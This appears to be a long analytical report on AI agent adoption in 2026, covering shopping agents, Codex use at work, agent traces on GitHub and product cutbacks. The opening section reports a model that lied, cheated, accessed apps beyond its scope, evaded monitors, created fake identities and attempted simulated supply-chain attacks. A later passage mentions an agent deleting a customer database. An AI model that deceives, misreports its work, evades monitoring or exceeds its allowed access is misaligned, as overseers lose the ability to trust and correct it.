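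OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that safety problems can hold agents back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help, the ability an always-on agent most needs. OpenAI had meant to use it in ChatGPT and Codex, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company had already paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

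The sequence of launches suggests that the effect was small. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios reported the pause. Scrapping that model's successor did not delay dots, and by December a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of Epoch AI's index.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it drew about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks on software maintainers and created fake identities. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence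 of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra made commercial as well as ethical sense. Firms make imperfect agents usable by checking their work, and those checks are much less useful when an agent misreports what it did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that executives reassured customers that dots would run on the better-behaved model. It also reports that the journalist Casey Newton got about two hours of work from his dot for 15 minutes of effort, and thought the benefits were as real as the risks.

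Jackson (2026) objects in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company shouldn't make this decision alone. This also matters for forecasting, because a company can change its voluntary standard when a competitor gets ahead.

So far, security concerns seem to have limited which models OpenAI sells and what its agents may do without approval, but have done less to stop it from selling agents. In December it began a free trial of dots for enterprise teams, and it plans to turn them on by default when the trial ends on 13 January 2027.

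## Consumer demand: browsing and shopping agents

In 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, but it struggled to find lasting demand for either. Purchases by agents grew very fast in late 2026, but agents still placed less than 1% of online orders over the Black Friday weekend.

### Four reasons for low use

Some people don't want a task done for them. Choosing a present can be a pleasure, and reordering coffee already takes seconds. Others don't know the agent exists, or have heard of it but can't think of a use for it. Still others have tried it and found it too slow or unreliable.

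A forecast depends on which of these reasons is most common, because some are much easier to fix. Advertising can reach people who haven't heard of an agent, and better models may win back people who tried one and gave up. If people would rather do the task themselves, improving the agent won't help much.

Usage figures can partly distinguish between the reasons for low use. Few people will try an agent if they don't know about it or see no use for it. If the problem is that the agent disappoints them, many will try it but few will return.

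### ChatGPT agent

The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the product, that ChatGPT agent's weekly users fell from 4 million around its launch in July 2025 to fewer than 1 million a few months later. ChatGPT had 35 million paying weekly users around the time of the launch, so the agent's users fell from about 11% of that number to under 3%. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

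OpenAI's internal goal was for 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 680 million weekly users to use the agent. That would have been about 68 million people, nearly twice the number who paid for ChatGPT. Only paying customers could use the agent, so OpenAI must either have planned to offer it to free users later or have set the goal for paying users alone. In that second case, the agent met the goal at launch and then lost at least three-quarters of its users.

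The low peak and the later fall probably have different causes. About 31 million paying users didn't use the agent even in its best week. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* reports that some of them didn't know it existed, and also describes the name as confusing. ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code, and OpenAI had described another feature, Deep Research, as an agent. The new product added a virtual browser, but the name didn't indicate this.

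The 3 million or more people who stopped using the agent had already found it, so lack of awareness can't explain the fall. The Information's source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. OpenAI limited Plus subscribers to 40 messages a month, barely more than one a day, which would have made it hard to form a habit.

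These explanations come mainly from an insider, not from a survey of users, so they don't show how many people left for each reason. OpenAI responded by turning to specialised products such as Shopping Research, which recommends things to buy. This suggests that it saw the lack of an obvious use as a large part of the problem. People can see what a specialised product is for, and a narrower product is also easier to make reliable. But Shopping Research leaves the buying to the user, so its success wouldn't show that people want an agent to act for them.

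### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. Until then, ChatGPT's product suggestions linked to shops' own websites. With Instant Checkout, a user might ask for hiking boots under $150 and see a "Buy" button beside one of the suggestions, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) explains. The user could then confirm the order, delivery address and payment without leaving the chat. The shop still handled delivery and returns. OpenAI planned to take a cut of each sale, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

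With Instant Checkout, the user chose the product and pressed the buy button, so it was closer to an assistant than an agent. Its failure is evidence about whether people will buy things in a chat, but only indirect evidence about whether they would let an agent shop for them.

OpenAI started with American users and Etsy sellers, and promised to add Shopify merchants and carts for several items, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* gives a figure closer to 30, which Shopify had confirmed a month earlier. Shopify has millions of merchants, so by either count ChatGPT users could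 almost never buy a Shopify product this way.

ChatGPT also had poor information about what was in stock. It got its product data by reading shops' websites or from feeds the shops supplied, and Forrester found that these usually covered only what was on sale on the site. Shops hadn't set stock aside for ChatGPT, so it could show items that had sold out, or exclusive products that a shop never meant to sell there. Payments also added work because they require heavy legal compliance. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed* quotes a search specialist who says that keeping tens of millions of product listings consistent in real time is a "decade-scale problem" that Google has already solved.

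Etsy offered millions of items through Instant Checkout from the start, so it is the best test of whether shoppers would have used the feature if more shops had joined. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), Etsy still didn't see a large volume of sales, although ChatGPT's recommendations did send visitors to its site. The Information likewise reported that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

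Walmart's experience suggests one reason. Shoppers bought products sold inside the chat only about a third as often as products that required a click through to Walmart's site. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said customers feared that buying items one at a time would mean receiving five boxes instead of one. Many already had other things in their Walmart cart. The comparison may involve different products, so the sale format might not explain the whole difference. But Danker's account suggests a flaw in Instant Checkout that OpenAI could fix, rather than a general dislike of buying through AI.

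Shops had their own reasons to resist. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature needed live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up, all of which shoppers would want. The executive also wanted to collect customer data, which mainly benefits the shop. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research company Circana, said shops want the chance to show customers other products and don't want to give someone else control of the relationship. These interests are a reason for caution about sellers' claims of what customers prefer, such as Expedia's claim that travellers would rather book with a brand they trust than inside an AI product.

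Forrester also surveyed people in the US, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI for answers. In March 2026, they said they used it least for completing purchases. But hardly any products were for sale inside these systems at the time, so the answer reflects limited supply as well as demand.

OpenAI withdrew the original version on 24 March. In *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, the company said that version lacked the flexibility it wanted, and that merchants could now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. Shopify planned to list its merchants' products in ChatGPT by default, with buyers paying on the merchant's own store through a browser inside the app, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026).

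Instant Checkout would probably have failed even if shoppers had loved it, because it had too few merchants and poor product data. Etsy's weak sales suggest that fixing both problems would not have been enough, because buying through ChatGPT wasn't much easier than buying on a shop's own site.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, announced on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026). Wallet gives an agent a payment token in place of the user's card number. US Pro subscribers got it first, through their Dots agents. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

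Instant Checkout required each shop to join a programme. Wallet lets an agent pay through a shop's existing systems, which removes much of the supply problem. Shops still have to avoid blocking the agent by accident, and their fraud filters must not flag its purchases as fraud. Steele points out that some shops and service providers ban agents deliberately.

Because the user approves every payment, Wallet mainly saves the work of finding the product and filling in forms. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Outside the US, a dot can do less. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, reports that OpenAI's British launch included an example of a dot shopping at Tesco for a Christmas dinner for six on a £60 budget. The dot could compare products and fill the basket but had to stop before payment.

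### Black Friday 2026

The Black Friday weekend, from 27 to 30 November, was the first large test of agents that can pay. Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, a marketing and technology consultancy, said that agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports that Oteh thought the share could reach 10% next year.

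The most detailed figures come from Forter, which screens online orders for fraud. According to Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), Forter found that agents placed 0.4% of orders and accounted for 0.2% of spending. These shares are hard to reconcile with Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which puts the average agent order at $218 and the average direct purchase at $98. At those averages, agents placing 0.4% of orders would account for about 0.9% of spending. The figures probably cover different sets of orders, but all the shares are consistent with Oteh's "less than 1%".

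Forter counts only orders placed by an agent, not purchases people made themselves after an AI product recommended the item. The table shows which agents placed the orders in the week of 23 November and how they usually paid. Some agents use a protocol, a standard connection through which a shop lets an agent handle checkout. The others work through the shop's web pages.

| Agent | Share of agent orders | Average order over 90 days | Checkout |
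|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shop's pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shop's pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Shop's pages |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Shop's pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

Agent orders over the weekend ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 holiday season. The multiple is large mainly because the starting level was tiny. If agents placed 0.4% of orders in 2026, they placed roughly one in 40,000 to 50,000 a year earlier.

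Growth during the autumn is more informative. By the end of November, agents were placing 16 times as many orders as in the first week of September, before Meta released Muse. Muse placed about half of the later orders, so orders from all other agents still grew about 7.5-fold. Some of this growth must be due to the holiday season, and some may be due to Forter getting better at recognizing agents.

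The way agents pay also changed. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agent orders went through shops' own pages, and the rest used protocols. By the week of 23 November, the share going through shops' pages had risen to 80%. If total orders in that September week were close to the previous week's, orders through protocols nearly quadrupled, while orders through shops' pages rose about 85-fold. The agents that didn't need merchants to join grew much faster, which supports the view that a shortage of participating merchants held Instant Checkout back. But Muse is also free, and Meta has promoted it heavily, as Konrad (2026) notes in *Data*.

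The true share could be somewhat higher than 0.4% because Forter's count may miss some agents. Perplexity's Comet isn't on the list, and the listed shares add up to 100%. Because Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, Forter may be counting its purchases as human ones. Merchants also have trouble tracking AI shopping. In PYMNTS Intelligence's October 2026 survey, *The Agent Advantage*, 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently follow AI-driven visits through to a purchase.

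The payments company Stripe saw a similar rise. Its Link wallet handled payments for about 200 agents in October, according to Konrad. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* that spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, and that 49% more shoppers used them. People shop more on Black Friday anyway, so these increases are weak evidence of demand for agents in particular. More usefully, one in three of these shoppers was using an agent for the first time, so the other two-thirds had used one before. At least some people have therefore gone back to shopping agents, whereas ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months.

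### Muse and dots

Muse seems to have avoided ChatGPT agent's problem of low public awareness. Ten days after its launch, it passed ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's App Store, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). That ranking reflects downloads, not continued use. Muse's share of agent orders is better evidence of use, but a few keen shoppers could account for many of those orders.

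Dots address a different weakness of ChatGPT agent, which waited for its user to think of a task. A dot can suggest tasks itself, which could help people who can't think of a use for an agent, provided the suggestions are good enough not to be a nuisance.

The potential audience is also much larger. 송 reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers by 2 December 2026, though not all of them have a plan that includes dots. A burst of early use, like the one ChatGPT agent had, would be unsurprising after a release of that size. The number of people still using dots in the spring will therefore be more informative than the number who try them in December.

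### Choosing and paying

Many more people use AI to choose products than to buy them. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites National Retail Federation figures showing that, before the Black Friday weekend, 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

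Distrust can't fully explain why so few people buy through agents. If 23% of adults would trust AI with a transaction and agents place 0.4% of orders, most of those people rarely or never let an agent pay. Some may not have access to a suitable agent, and it is easier to express trust in a survey than to give an agent your card details.

Others may have found that agents choose badly. Wahba describes a test in which Visa had 22 personal agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. A shopper who has to check the agent's choice saves little time on a simple purchase.

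Another explanation, from Huxiu, is that online shops have already made paying very easy. Shoppers spend most of their time comparing laptops or planning a trip, and an AI product can do that work without handling the payment. On this view, agents should do best with expensive and complicated purchases. Forter's data partly support this, since agent orders for travel average $509. But 72% of agent orders are for less than $200, so people also use agents for fairly ordinary shopping.

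OpenAI's data on ChatGPT requests also suggest strong demand for advice. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports figures OpenAI released in October, based on a monthly sample of a million consumer messages that an AI model sorted by topic. "Practical guidance" has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, while the work-related share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

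People who ask for practical guidance usually do the task themselves, so these requests could mean that they want to stay in charge. The requests could equally be for tasks they would hand over if they knew an agent could do them well. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because people mostly ask ChatGPT for things they already believe it can do. The data also exclude OpenAI's business customers and Codex users, and so miss much of the work people already use agents for.

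## Demand at work: why software development came first

People have adopted agents faster for work than for shopping, starting with software development. Programming suits agents unusually well, and the reasons help predict which other kinds of work will follow.

### From 1 million weekly users to 35 million

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February 2026, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Fortune (2026) put the number above 1.6 million in early March, after OpenAI released a new model and a desktop app. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million on 2 June. Developers were still the largest group, but about a fifth of users were knowledge workers, who mostly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. This group was growing more than three times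 as fast as developers.

In July OpenAI began counting users of Codex together with those of ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. The total passed 10 million by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI announced a total of more than 35 million, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That was equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users at the time.

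| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex | 董 |
| Early March | Over 1.6 million | Codex | Fortune |
| End of May | 5 million | Codex | The Next Web |
| 21 July | Over 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| 29 September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 新浪网 |

The July figures partly reflect a promotion. When the count reached 6 million, OpenAI reset everyone's usage allowance and suspended the five-hour limits on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. It reset allowances again at 7 million and 8 million, according to 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), which also criticizes OpenAI for never explaining who counted as an active user. OpenAI had just moved Codex into the main ChatGPT desktop app, so some of the new users may have been ChatGPT customers who tried Codex once.

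The growth up to the end of May is better evidence of demand, because it came before the promotion and involved only Codex. Unlike ChatGPT agent, which peaked around its launch, Codex started small and grew. But the total can rise even when many users leave, as long as more join, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of Codex's February users were still using it in September.

### Who uses Codex, and how much

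Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, examined OpenAI's usage records up to 11 June. AI classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't read the messages. OpenAI supplied all the data and employed or paid all six authors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stresses that every figure therefore comes from the company selling the agents.

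The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. The researchers compared Codex use in three groups: individuals on personal plans, including the free one; members of outside organisations on business plans; and OpenAI's own workers. The table shows how their use differed. A skill is a saved set of instructions that the agent can reuse, for example to produce a weekly report in a team's usual format.

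| Measure | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the tokens that both products wrote | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in the past week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

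Codex's share of tokens is much larger than its share of users because an agent produces tokens at every step of a task, and a few people run it constantly. At outside organisations, the average engineer got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The combined token share therefore shows where computing is used, but greatly overstates how many people have changed the way they work.

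Running several agents at once is a clearer sign of such a change, because the person has to divide up the work and review the results. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at some point each week. Among OpenAI's workers, 28.6% ran five or more. Most users outside OpenAI gave one agent one job at a time.

People also began to request longer tasks. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or longer rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. An AI model estimated these times from the wording of the requests, in a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The study doesn't report how often Codex succeeded at the tasks.

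Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as a preview of other firms once the obstacles to using agents are gone. Its workers have no usage limits, know the models well and get training from colleagues. The researchers argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people would use Codex similarly wherever it was available. The large gap in use between OpenAI and other firms suggests that access to files, staff skills and ways of reviewing the work matter too. This inference is reasonable, but OpenAI is a poor guide to how much other firms will use agents, because its staff build the product, have strong reasons to use it, and do work that resembles what it was made for.

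### Traces of agents on GitHub

Evidence independent of sellers comes from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 public projects for signs of 63 coding agents and found them in 22.2% of the projects by 21 February 2026.

The researchers first searched for file names. Many coding agents read standing instructions from a file with a set name, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Some projects keep this file private but name it in a public list of files to leave out. The researchers found the file or a listing of it in 15,467 projects. In the remaining 112,551, they checked commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, because an agent often signs a commit as co-author or leaves its name on a proposed change. This added 12,951 projects, for a total of 28,418.

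The researchers also calculated a higher estimate, 28.7% of the sample, which they call a very rough approximation. Only 61% of the projects with agent files had visible agent commits, so the commit search evidently misses many projects that use agents. If it also found only 61% of the agent-using projects among those without agent files, the total for that group would be about 21,220 (12,951 ÷ 0.61). The estimate adds all 15,467 projects with agent files to that number, which assumes that each of them uses an agent.

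Two researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 proposed changes, and found that clear false alarms made up no more than about 2% of any group. The bigger risk of overcounting is that a single trace is enough to count a project as an adopter, even if only one contributor tried an agent once. Even a signed commit doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

Several gaps in the data push the estimate down. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its signature, and a programmer who saves the agent's work by hand leaves no trace of the agent. The study also doesn't cover private company code, where employers pay for the subscriptions. The researchers drew up their list of projects in August 2025, so it leaves out any started later. Agent use is most common in newer projects. The researchers found agent files or mentions of agents in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and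 8% of the oldest tenth.

Robbes and colleagues think they undercounted, and they are probably right about the share of projects that have tried an agent. But the share that depends on one must be much smaller than 22%.

Neither study shows that agents make programmers more productive. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that does not mean OpenAI got 13 times as much legal work done. Robbes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which developers using the coding tool Cursor were 19% less productive, although they believed it was helping. Another study they cite found that projects sped up in the first two months after adopting Cursor, but the code grew more complex and triggered more automated warnings. These results are a reason to measure productivity separately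 from usage, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so the results are not a guide to productivity in late 2026.

### What makes programming easy to hand over

Johnston and colleagues suggest that software came first because it is digital, its results can be verified, and programmers can split it into small parts. Verification probably matters most. Programmers routinely write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. An agent can run the tests, read the error message, change the code and try again before a person looks at it. In the terms used earlier for long tasks, tests raise the share of errors the agent repairs. Developers also train models heavily on code because its results can be verified.

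Mistakes in code are also easy to undo. Programmers use software that keeps every earlier version of a project, so they can reverse a bad change with one command if they catch it before release. This software doesn't protect live systems, such as the customer database that a Replit agent deleted.

Coding agents get their tasks from programmers, who can usually judge the results. Their judgement is also useful before the work starts. Robbes and colleagues describe a study of 19 developers in which those who broke a job into pieces for the agent did better than those who handed it over whole. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked information the team knew but had never written down. Programmers can put much of this information in instruction files, which researchers searched for in the GitHub study. About an eighth of projects with such files had more than 1,000 lines in them.

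Finally, a coding agent can do nearly everything through text. Suppose a company changes its name and has to correct 20 documents. A text-based agent can replace the name in all of them with one typed command. A browser agent has to open each document, find the name, select it, type the new one and save, which takes about 100 steps in total, and it needs a new screenshot after each step to see what happened. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the browser agent has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake, compared with 99% for the text-based agent. Text also makes failures easier to notice, since a failed command usually returns an error message, while a click on the wrong button may open a page that looks normal.

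The companies have drawn the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* describes an industry moving towards command-line tools such as Claude Code while browser agents struggle to attract users. It also says Anthropic was developing its coding agents into general assistants. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Work.

Part of the reason programmers use Codex most must simply be that OpenAI made it for them. At first it ran only from a command line, which would have put off most other people. But that can't be the whole reason. OpenAI built ChatGPT agent for general tasks, such as making a financial model, and most of its users left. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, nearly half of all actions are in software engineering, although those customers can build whatever they like.

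### Customer service, finance and legal work

If these reasons are right, agents should spread soonest to the jobs where most of them apply. The table compares software development with three other kinds of office work.

| | Software | Customer service | Finance | Legal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer check the result? | Often, with tests | Rarely | Partly, since totals must match | Hardly at all |
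| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, before release | Not once the customer has acted on it | Draft entries yes, payments often not | Drafts yes, filings and missed deadlines often not |
| Can the user judge the result? | Usually | Often not | Usually | Yes, but by slow reading |
| Can the agent work through text? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, except on some bank sites | Mostly |

Customer service results are the hardest to judge. A programmer can recognise bad code, but a customer who gets the wrong answer about a refund may not know the firm's rules, and the firm may learn of the mistake only from a complaint. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of its service chats and did the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, which was harder to measure than the number of chats, and Klarna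 began hiring people for the work again.

Customer service does have the advantage that the same questions come up thousands of times. A firm can learn from experience that its agent is good at tracing parcels and poor at disputed charges, and then send it only the parcel questions. Agents will therefore probably take over customer service one type of question at a time.

Finance looks more like software development. When an agent reconciles a month's accounts, the balance in the firm's books has to match the bank's, so the agent can use a mismatch to detect an error. This check misses some errors, such as an expense recorded in the wrong category, but an accountant can review the entries before anyone closes the books. Most of the data is also already in spreadsheets. Finance teams were among the first users of ChatGPT Work, and The Next Web reports that they used it to collect data, reconcile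 figures and build presentations for month-end reports. Paying bills is riskier, because a firm may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

Legal work is a harder case for this explanation. It consists largely of text, a lawyer can judge a draft, and a bad draft does no harm if it stays in the office. But legal work has no automatic test. A computer can confirm that a cited case exists but not that the case supports the argument, so a lawyer has to read everything. Legal staff at outside organisations used Codex very little, with an average share of tokens of 1.9%. This fits the view that automatic checking matters most.

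OpenAI's own legal department fits this explanation less well. In January 2026 its staff, like the company's recruiters, did almost none of their AI work in Codex. Codex's share of tokens in such departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% a month later. Contracts didn't become easier to check over those months. Johnston and colleagues point to better tools and to a company-wide push with training sessions and regular feedback. So a lack of automatic tests seems to delay the use of agents but not prevent it, at least where the employer is determined to adopt them. The figures don't include how much time the lawyers spent checking the results, which would determine whether another firm should copy OpenAI.

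### What firms have bought

In January 2025 Sam Altman predicted that the first agents would join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI later halved its forecast for 2025 agent revenue to $1.4 billion, which implies an original figure of about $2.8 billion. The cut came at about the same time as the fall in ChatGPT agent's use, but The Information doesn't say which products were behind it. Even the lower forecast was a large sum for a new kind of product. It is also a poor guide to 2026, since nearly all of Codex's growth came afterwards.

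Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, launched Agentforce in October 2024 to handle service and sales work. In December 2025 it reported 18,500 Agentforce deals, of which 9,500 were paid, and annualized revenue of more than $540 million. That is about $57,000 a year per paid deal and a little over 1% of Salesforce's total revenue. Because nearly half of the deals brought in no revenue from Agentforce, the 18,500 total is a poor measure of demand. The figures are also a year old, and this market changes quickly.

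Microsoft sells tools for building agents, as well as Agent 365, which lets a firm track all the agents it runs, including those from other companies. Microsoft evidently expects its customers to have many agents to manage. On 29 September, OpenAI announced "specialist dots", agents for accounting, marketing and legal work that an employer sets up centrally for its staff. They can connect to Agent 365, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). They could give firms outside software development some of what they have lacked, because one person can write the instructions and connect the files for a whole department.

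OpenAI also says that 2.5 million businesses use its products, but the figure doesn't separate agents from ordinary chat. At organisations with business plans in June, about five in six active users hadn't used Codex in the previous four weeks, so companies evidently find it much easier to buy access than to get employees to use it.

There is little public evidence on how many company trials lead to regular use. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that firms would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risk. Journalists often quote this figure, but it is a forecast, not a count of cancelled projects. Software development has at least some named successes. Fortune reported that Cisco, Nvidia and Rakuten had introduced Codex across their developer teams by March 2026.

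The GitHub study comes closest to a count. Among projects with signs of agent files and at least ten commits since adopting an agent, about 42% had visible agent help with at least 5% of those commits, which suggests regular use. Another 32% had less visible help, and 27% had none visible. Some of that last group had tried an agent and given up, while others hid its signature. To see which was more common, Robbes and colleagues examined the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in visible agent activity. Half had since added or updated an agent's files, so many of the projects that seemed to have dropped their agents were probably still using them.

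## Why developers cut back agent products

Between December 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's largest technology companies all cut back at least one agent product, and most of them also launched others. These cutbacks are easy to mistake for a decision to abandon agents.

### Five kinds of cutback

A cutback can be any of five decisions, though headlines often treat them all as a retreat from agents. In a delay, the developer slows or stops work on a product but intends to resume it. In a closure, customers lose the product. In a merger, they get its features inside another product, usually the developer's main assistant. A developer can also narrow a product to fewer tasks, as OpenAI did in March 2026 when it dropped Instant Checkout and concentrated on helping ChatGPT users find products. Or it can ration a product by price, as OpenAI did when it first limited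 dots to its more expensive plans.

A company usually rations an agent product because demand exceeds what it can afford to serve, but it may close one because hardly anyone wants it. A company can also cut back the same product in more than one way, as OpenAI did when it first rationed Operator and then merged it into ChatGPT agent.

The table lists the main cases. Companies seldom explain such decisions in detail, so most of the causes are inferences.

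| Product | Decision | Date | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's health and shopping agents, and Pulse | Delay | December 2025 | Competition for ChatGPT |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Rationing, then closure | Closed 4 May 2026 | Computing cost; newer agents |
| User-made agents in Doubao (ByteDance) and Qwen (Alibaba) | Closure | 15 July 2026 | New regulation |
| QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong (Alibaba) | Merger | 3 August 2026 | Duplicate products |
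| Plus One (Every) | Replacement by one shared agent | October 2026 | Upkeep; weak use |
| Yuanqi (Tencent) | Closure | 9 November 2026 | Duplicate products |
| Coze enterprise plans (ByteDance) | Phased closure | New sales ended 30 November 2026 | Small market; duplicate products; better models |
| QClaw (Tencent) | Closure | Due 24 December 2026 | Duplicate products |
| Dispatch (Anthropic) | Closure to new users | 2026 | A better replacement |

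### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted to improve the product's speed, reliability and personalization. To free people for this work, OpenAI would delay advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* adds that Altman planned to move staff between teams temporarily, and that OpenAI had unveiled the health, shopping and Pulse features only a few months earlier.

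OpenAI's stated reason was competition with ChatGPT, its main product. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* reported that Gemini 3, which Google had released in November, beat ChatGPT on several tests. Android Authority reported that Gemini was also catching up in active users. Altman told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

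OpenAI faced problems with ChatGPT itself as well as Google's new model. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI, whose alerts run from yellow through orange to red, had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that it felt colder, was too cautious and helped less with simple tasks.

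Most of this comes from press reports. The Journal and The Information described the memo, and other outlets repeated their accounts. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press. The reports differ on how much agent work Altman delayed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing The Information, reports that he delayed "autonomous AI agents" in general, while MacRumors' summary of The Information's reporting mentions only shopping agents.

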